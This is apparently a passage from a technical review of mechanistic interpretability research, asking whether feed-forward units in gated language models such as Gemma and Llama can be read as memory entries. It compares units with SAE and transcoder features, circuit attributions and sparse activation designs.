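Clamping the gate doesn't change the large negative coefficients, so testing them requires a separate experiment. One could leave each unit's gate unchanged and set its coefficient to zero whenever the gate score is positive and the linear score has a particular sign. Because a unit's sign is a convention, removing all the negative coefficients in a layer would delete an arbitrary half of every unit's strong responses. The experimenter would have to test both signs for each unit separately, then check whether most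 units have one sign that can be removed without hurting the model's performance.

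## Whether strongly active units can be read as memory entries

If strongly active units are memory entries, a person should be able to name what each one retrieves. Experiments with thresholds, ReLU and signs can't show whether this is possible, because even a sparse layer's units may each have several unrelated meanings. Two papers tested gated models more directly. Ye and colleagues compared hidden units with the features of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and transcoders to see which are easier to describe. Arora and colleagues looked for the units that determine a model's prediction and checked whether the descriptions of those units fit the task.

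### Units and trained features on the same tests

Ye and colleagues used SAEBench, a set of tests designed for SAEs, treating a unit's coefficient as a feature's activation and its value vector as the feature's direction. They tested every layer of five models, and their main results are for the middle layers of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, both gated. They also tested a version of the layer that keeps only ten coefficients per token and sets the rest to zero.

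The SAEs and transcoders came from public collections, but no public transcoder was available for the Llama model. The Gemma layer has 9,216 units, while its transcoder has 16,384 features and its SAE has about as many. Roughly 100 SAE or transcoder features are active per token. Ye and colleagues also scored layers with random weights as a baseline.

The table shows six of the measures:

- Explained variance is the share of the variation in the layer's output that the units or features reproduce.
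- For the explanation score, GPT-4o describes a feature from texts that activate it, then uses the description to guess which of 14 new texts activate it.
- Probing is the accuracy of a simple classifier that predicts a property such as sentiment from a handful of features.
- Absorption measures how far a simple concept, such as "starts with S", is spread over extra features, so lower is better.
- Isolation is the probability that editing one fact about an entity, such as Japan's capital, leaves its other facts unchanged.
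- Bias removal measures how much of a classifier's reliance on a misleading cue, such as gender in a test of profession, disappears when one deletes the 20 features most responsible for it.

| Model and method | Explained variance | Explanation | Probing | Absorption | Isolation | Bias removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, plain units | 1.000 | 0.710 | 0.827 | 0.000 | 0.952 | 0.041 |
| Gemma, top ten units | 0.160 | 0.772 | 0.768 | 0.000 | 0.943 | 0.045 |
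| Gemma, SAE | 0.699 | 0.782 | 0.846 | 0.087 | 0.985 | 0.170 |
| Gemma, transcoder | 0.637 | 0.790 | 0.854 | 0.025 | 0.940 | 0.104 |
| Gemma, random weights | 1.000 | 0.679 | 0.798 | 0.007 | – | 0.004 |
| Llama, plain units | 1.000 | 0.751 | 0.876 | 0.000 | 0.955 | 0.048 |
| Llama, top ten units | 0.238 | 0.807 | 0.832 | 0.000 | 0.954 | 0.030 |
| Llama, SAE | 0.594 | 0.817 | 0.879 | 0.097 | 0.993 | 0.219 |
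| Llama, random weights | 1.000 | 0.656 | 0.837 | 0.002 | – | 0.053 |

Weighting each coefficient by the length of its value vector hardly changed any score, probably because these lengths fall in a narrow range.

Ye and colleagues conclude that SAEs and transcoders have only a limited advantage over the layer's own units. However, the results for random layers show that several of these tests are poor measures of readability. In both models, a random layer scores higher on probing than the ten strongest units of the trained layer. Absorption is also close to zero in the random layers, so a low value isn't evidence that units have clear meanings.

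The explanation score separates trained from random layers better. Keeping only the top ten coefficients per token closes 90% of the gap between the random layer's score and the SAE's in Gemma and 94% in Llama, while the plain units close 30% and 59%. But the random layers kept all their coefficients, so a random layer with only ten per token would also have to be scored to show how much of the improvement comes from the cut to ten.

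The absolute scores are hard to interpret. As Ye and colleagues describe the test, two of the 14 texts activate the feature, so answering "inactive" every time would score 86%, higher than any method in the table. The intervals around the scores are about ±0.25, wide enough to include the random layer's score.

The SAEs have their largest advantage on bias removal, where deleting 20 SAE features has about four times the effect of deleting 20 units. In Llama, the trained units do no better than random ones. Ye and colleagues give this test little weight because its results change a lot with the number of deleted features. Another test measures how often an edit changes the intended fact, and no method succeeds more than about 1% of the time.

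### A rating by eye

One author also rated 200 features from the Gemma layer, 50 chosen at random from each method, without being told which method each came from. For each feature, the rater saw the ten texts that activated it most strongly in a collection of 200 million tokens. The rater then judged whether the feature responded to a surface pattern such as the word "now", a concept such as coasts or recipes, or nothing the rater could identify.

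| Method | Surface pattern | Concept | No clear pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain units | 6 | 8 | 36 |
| Top ten units | 9 | 9 | 32 |
| SAE | 6 | 9 | 35 |
| Transcoder | 16 | 11 | 23 |

Of the 50 features examined per method, 15 were readable for the SAE and 14 for the plain units. With so few features, a true difference of nearly 20 percentage points in either direction could easily go undetected. The transcoder had 27 readable features, a lead over the plain units too large to explain by chance alone. Most of the extra ones respond to surface patterns, and Ye and colleagues emphasize that all methods have nearly the same number of conceptual features.

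The rating may not have been fully blind for the plain units. In a separate task, an annotator who had studied labelled examples guessed which method each feature came from. The annotator was right for 86% of the plain units, because their activations are small and vary a lot. For the other three methods, the annotator was right 13–28% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

In either case, about 70% of the plain units had no pattern that the rater could see. Geva and colleagues' annotators, by contrast, found a pattern for every unit they examined in a ReLU model. But they used a different standard, accepting any pattern that occurred in at least three of 25 texts, and many of Gemma's units might meet it too. The same raters would need to apply the same rules to both kinds of layer to tell whether gating makes units harder to read.

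### How much of the output ten units supply

The top-ten version gets explanation scores close to the SAE's, but it reproduces only 16% of the variance in the Gemma layer's output and 24% in the Llama layer's. The plain layer reproduces all of the output by definition, but its units score lower. Neither version therefore gives a complete account of the layer in units as easy to explain as SAE features.

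The SAE explains far more variance (70% and 59%), but in Gemma it uses about ten times as many active features. A fairer comparison would give both the same number of active entries and measure explained variance and readability together.

Ten units still explain more of the variance than a Laplace distribution of coefficients would suggest. Under that distribution, the ten largest coefficients would account for about 3% of the total squared size in the Gemma layer and 2% in the Llama layer. The comparison is rough because explained variance also depends on how the value vectors combine and, in Gemma, on a rescaling step after the sum. But a few units on each token probably stand out more than a Laplace distribution would predict.

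### Negative coefficients in the comparison

Ye and colleagues choose the top ten coefficients by absolute value, as their appendix specifies, so the ten can include strongly negative ones. But they count a unit as active only if its coefficient is above zero. So a unit that strongly subtracts its value vector can be among the ten that make up the layer's output, yet count as inactive when a person or GPT-4o looks for its meaning.

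The sign of a gated unit's coefficient is a convention, so the rating covers an arbitrary half of each unit's strong responses. A unit with no clear pattern on its positive side may have one on its negative side. Rating the two signs separately would turn 9,216 units into 18,432 candidate entries, slightly more than the transcoder has.

The rule also affects the explanation score. A plain gated unit has a positive coefficient on roughly half of all tokens, so almost any passage contains a token that activates it. In the top-ten version, a unit is active only when its coefficient is positive and among the ten largest. This stricter definition may be why the same units seem easier to explain. Explained variance and probing don't depend on the sign convention, because the layer's output stays the same and the probing classifier can give a flipped coefficient the opposite weight.

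### Transcoder features with no matching unit

Similar scores could mean that the transcoder had rediscovered the layer's own units. To check, Ye and colleagues found the value vector in the Gemma layer with the highest cosine similarity to each transcoder feature, and the feature with the highest similarity to each unit's value vector. Another author then compared the top texts for a sample of these pairs. Pairs with a cosine below 0.3 almost never had the same meaning, while more than 60% of those above 0.9 did.

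By these cut-offs, 66% of the transcoder's features have no counterpart among the units, and 41% of the units have none among the features. Only 527 pairs match closely, which is 5.7% of the units and 3.2% of the features.

Ye and colleagues suggest two explanations. The transcoder may have separated mixed units into simpler features, or it may have produced features that the layer does not use. The second is a real possibility because earlier work found that SAEs can produce readable features even from a transformer with random weights.

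A feature can also lack a matching unit because the layer spreads it over many units. If a direction is the equal sum of $n$ perpendicular value vectors of the same length, its cosine with each one is $1/\sqrt{n}$. This is 0.71 for two units and 0.32 for ten, and it falls below 0.3 only with 12 or more. Such spreading fits the replacement view, on which concepts are patterns across units. The measurement doesn't show whether the unmatched features are spread out in this way, but one could find out by trying to rebuild each from a small set of value vectors.

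The sign convention also affects this test, because Ye and colleagues take the highest cosine rather than the largest absolute cosine. A unit whose value vector points exactly opposite to a transcoder feature would have a cosine of −1 with it and count as a mismatch, even though flipping the unit's sign would make the match perfect. The true shares without a counterpart are therefore probably lower than 66% and 41%.

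The matched units were also easier to read. In a further rating, 23 of 50 units that closely match a feature of the separately trained transcoder had a clear pattern, compared with 9 of 50 units without a match. Among the unmatched transcoder features, 20 had a clear pattern and 23 did not (these counts add up to 43, although the other groups have 50), so matching units can't be the only source of readable features.

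### The units behind subject-verb agreement

Arora and colleagues measured how units affect a model's predictions. Their main test uses sentence openings such as "The parents", which takes "are", and "The parent", which takes "is". In harder versions, another noun comes between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars". They tested the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, using 300 training pairs for each of four sentence types and 40 held-out pairs.

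The goal is to find a circuit, a small part of the network that produces the behaviour. Let $M$ be the model's score for the right verb form minus its score for the wrong one. To test a circuit $C$, Arora and colleagues keep its units as they are and hold every other unit at its average over the dataset. The circuit's faithfulness is

$$\frac{M(C) - M(\varnothing)}{M(\text{full model}) - M(\varnothing)} ,$$

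where $\varnothing$ means that every unit is held at its average. A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit alone restores the behaviour. They also run the reverse test, in which the circuit's units are at their averages and the others are free. The result should be close to 0, since otherwise the behaviour survives without the circuit.

There are too many units to test each one, so the method estimates their importance. For a sentence $x$ and its counterpart $x'$, a unit's attribution is

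$$\big(m_i(x) - m_i(x')\big)\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial m_i} ,$$

the change in its coefficient times the effect of a small change in that coefficient on $M$. The circuit consists of the units with the highest attributions. Flipping a unit's sign changes the sign of both factors, so the attribution stays the same, and the choice of units does not depend on the convention.

A plain derivative is unreliable in a deep network with many nonlinear functions, so the method, called RelP, freezes the attention patterns, the normalization factors and the sigmoid inside SiLU at their values on the given sentence. With the sigmoid frozen at $s = \sigma(g)$, a coefficient is $s\,g\,l$, a constant times the two scores. For the unit with a gate score of 2 and a linear score of 3, multiplying each score by its derivative gives 5.28 in both cases. These add up to twice the coefficient, so RelP halves both.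 The two scores therefore get equal credit in every unit, so RelP can't help decide which set of weights acts as the key.

With RelP, about 200 units gave near-perfect results on both tests, though Arora and colleagues give the number as around 100 in their summary of findings. They count a unit separately at each token position, so a six-token opening has about 2.75 million unit-position pairs across the model's 32 layers. The circuit contains less than 0.01% of these pairs. It has even fewer distinct units, because some appear at more than one position. In one sentence type, unit 12056 of layer 19 is in the circuit at the subject, the preposition after it and the noun before the verb.

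Circuits made of units were about as small as circuits made of SAE features. Earlier comparisons had favoured SAEs for two reasons. They used the coordinates of the layer's output instead of the coefficients, which required circuits about 100 times as large. They also used integrated gradients, an older attribution method that averages the derivative over several steps between the two inputs. With that method, units needed somewhat larger circuits than SAE features, and RelP removed this difference. In the smaller Gemma-2-2B, units performed nearly as well as SAE features but did not clearly match them.

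### Few important units among thousands of active ones

A circuit of 200 may seem to contradict the evidence on functional sparsity, by which a single layer of this model needs about 6,900 coefficients to keep 99% of its performance. But a unit can be active on a sentence and make no difference to the choice between "is" and "are". For the last layer, with the final normalization held fixed, the change in $M$ between the two sentences that comes from the units is

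$$\sum_i \big(m_i(x) - m_i(x')\big)\; v_i \cdot (u_{\text{are}} - u_{\text{is}}) ,$$

where $u_{\text{are}}$ and $u_{\text{is}}$ are the rows of the output matrix for the two words. A unit drops out of this sum if its coefficient is the same in both sentences, or if its value vector favours neither word over the other.

Suppose unit A has a coefficient of 5 in both sentences, so it contributes nothing to the difference. Unit B goes from 0 to 4, but its value vector is perpendicular to $u_{\text{are}} - u_{\text{is}}$, so it contributes nothing either. Unit C goes from −1 to 1, and its value vector has a dot product of 0.5 with $u_{\text{are}} - u_{\text{is}}$, so it contributes 1. Ranking the units by their coefficients on the sentence that calls for "are" would put unit C last, even though it is the only one that contributes to the difference.

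The list of strongly active units therefore differs from the list of units that cause a prediction. A full account of what a layer retrieved for "parents" would cover all the active units, including those that concern family, age or the topic of the passage. Only the units that respond to number and affect the verb are needed to explain why the model wrote "are", so a small circuit is not evidence that a layer retrieves only a few entries per token.

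The test also makes circuits small by holding the other units at their averages. The sentences in one dataset have similar structures, so these averages still carry the information the sentences share, such as that a verb comes next. The circuit only has to supply the difference between singular and plural. Arora and colleagues repeated one version of the comparison using zeros instead of averages, and units again gave smaller circuits than the other directions they tried. But a list of units that had to account for the whole prediction, across unrelated texts, would be much longer.

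### From Dallas to Austin

A second task is closer to the idea of a memory because it requires two steps of recall. Arora and colleagues asked the chat version of the model 50 questions of the form "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" To answer this example, the model has to recall that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin.

For the Dallas question, 257 units each had a RelP attribution of at least 0.5% of the total. Arora and colleagues picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, four for the ideas of a capital, a state, Dallas and Texas, and two for saying a capital and saying "Austin". The descriptions came from an earlier project, in which a language model wrote 20 candidates for each unit and the researchers kept the one that best predicted the unit's activations.

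They then multiplied the coefficients of one group at a time by a number between −4 and 4. This changed the model's top answer for every group except the one for states, and the new answers fitted the descriptions. When they suppressed the Texas units, for example, the model still named a state capital, but the wrong one. They also changed the coefficient of just one unit, unit 8079 in layer 23, which responds to "is" in sentences about state capitals. This made the model answer with the state instead of its capital on most of the 50 questions.

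This is good evidence that some units in a SwiGLU model behave like memory entries, because people can name their content and changing them changes what the model recalls. But the 23 units are fewer than a tenth of those that mattered for the Dallas question, and the researchers chose them because their descriptions made sense. They also removed by hand 12 units that were active at many token positions in every dataset and may supply only a constant part of the output. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many units for a person to interpret easily.

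Describing each unit's positive and negative coefficients separately avoids the sign problem in the SAEBench comparison. Of the 23 units in the Dallas circuit, 13 had negative coefficients, including unit 8079. A method that used only positive values would have missed those 13, which is about the number one would expect if each unit's sign is a matter of chance.

The descriptions of a unit's positive and negative sides are only sometimes related. Unit 10537 in layer 29 is active before forms of "to be" in several languages, with a negative coefficient before the Italian "siano" and a positive one before the Dutch "zijn". Unit 12056 in layer 19, which also appears in the agreement circuit, is negative on plural subjects in English. On its positive side, it responds less cleanly to Spanish and Portuguese forms of "to be able to". Unit 12056 is easier to describe as two entries with opposite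 contents than as a single key that can match or fail to match.

A description based on a unit's top texts can also miss what the unit does in a task. Arora and colleagues gave the model 10,000 addition problems and searched for units whose attribution depended on the last digit of the sum. For each of the ten digits, they found at least one unit that separated matching from non-matching sums very well. As a check, they searched for units that tracked remainders after division by numbers such as 3 and 7, which should play no role in decimal addition, and found none. One unit that is almost perfectly tied to sums ending in 7 has a description about years in the history of US presidents. That description may be right for ordinary text, where years ending in 7 are common, but a reader would not expect from it that the unit has a role in arithmetic. The unit could have one general meaning that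 covers both uses, or two separate meanings.

When Arora and colleagues asked the model for antonyms in nine languages, they found hundreds of units tied to the language and dozens tied to the concept or the type of contrast, such as temperature, but none that was active for the antonym relation in general. The model may represent that relation across several units or in its attention layers.

### Whether sparsity makes units easier to read

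If units were easier to read when fewer were active, a developer could improve readability by training for sparsity. A better way to test this is to train models with different activation functions and compare the results. Keeping only the top ten coefficients doesn't test it, because the units themselves don't change.

Anthropic researchers did this before SAEs became common. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the activation function in ungated transformers with

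$$\mathrm{SoLU}(z) = z \odot \mathrm{softmax}(z) ,$$

where $z$ is the vector of all the scores in a layer. Since softmax makes units compete, a few large scores suppress the small ones. The scores (4, 1, 4, 1) become approximately (2, 0, 2, 0), and (1, 1, 1, 1) becomes (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25). A concept that has one unit to itself keeps its strength, while one spread over many units shrinks, which should encourage the model to give concepts their own units.

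Raters who didn't know which model a unit came from spent one or two minutes reading the texts that activated it most strongly. They called the unit interpretable if one rule covered at least 80% of the strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, the share of interpretable units rose from about 35% to about 60%. In the largest model, with 64 layers and about 50 billion parameters, it rose only from 33% to 42%. Elhage and colleagues don't know why the gain was smaller, but they suggest that larger models may have more sophisticated units, which would take longer than two minutes to understand.

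On its own, SoLU made models perform like ordinary ones 30–50% smaller. Adding a layer normalization after it restored the performance, but this also complicates the result. Normalization divides a vector by its overall size, so it can enlarge a pattern that SoLU has just shrunk. It also cancels the denominator of the softmax:

$$\mathrm{LN}(\mathrm{SoLU}(z)) = \mathrm{LN}(z \odot e^{z}) .$$

The competition between units therefore affects the activations that a rater sees before the normalization but not what the rest of the model receives. A 16-layer model with the extra normalization but without SoLU had about half of the gain in interpretable units, so the gain can't all come from the activation function.

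Elhage and colleagues suspect that the models kept features spread over many units and passed them on as small activations. To check, one of them sorted about a thousand texts for a unit that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". Many more of the weakly activating texts were unrelated to those words after the normalization than before it. The check was informal and not blind. If they are right, SoLU made some concepts easier to read but hid others, and someone who looked only at the strong activations could wrongly believe they understood the whole layer.

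Elhage and colleagues later added a warning about their rating, which also applies to the one by Ye and colleagues. The texts that activate a unit most strongly show only whether it has one meaning when it is strongly active. Elhage and colleagues had hoped that units that pass this test would also have one meaning at lower activations, but further experiments made them doubt it, especially for models designed to make strong activations easy to interpret.

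Wider layers don't seem to help either. In the Pythia family of ungated models, Ye and colleagues found an explanation score of 0.727 for layers with 2,048 units and 0.693 for layers with 20,480. The models with wider layers are also larger and probably represent more concepts, which could offset the benefit of having more units.

More recently, Schug proposed a layer with built-in sparsity, made of sparsely gated linear units with eight active units per channel. In Schug's tests, models with this layer predicted text competitively with dense and mixture-of-experts models trained with the same amount of computation. Adding an activation function to the selected units made prediction worse, raising perplexity from 18.2 to between 20.6 and 21.1.

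Schug studied the meaning of whole selections instead of single units by comparing tokens' gating weights in a four-layer model trained on simple children's stories. In a plot of these weights for 128 unseen stories, characters' names formed a group close to the pronouns, and forms of "to be" and punctuation marks had groups of their own. For the word "dog" in a new sentence, the most similar selections in a reference collection included those for other animals. For "wore", even the nearest selections were distant and had no obvious connection.

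Groups like these might also appear in the coefficients of an ordinary dense layer, since similar words have similar inputs. To show that sparse selection produces the groups, one would have to run the same analysis on both kinds of layer. The gating weights also leave out each unit's linear score, so two tokens with identical weights can receive contributions of opposite sign from the same unit.

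Schug also tested factual recall with prompts such as "The turtle was", which the training stories often continue with "slow". Schug kept the prompt but replaced its selection weights with those from a prompt about another noun, then measured how far the prediction moved towards that noun's adjective. The effect was moderate, but stronger at the noun than at the last word before the answer, and stronger when all four layers were replaced than when any one was. In this small model, the layers seem to retrieve the associated fact together, as soon as the noun appears. The result supports reading a selection of units as part of a memory lookup, but leaves open whether any one of the eight units in a channel has a meaning of its own.
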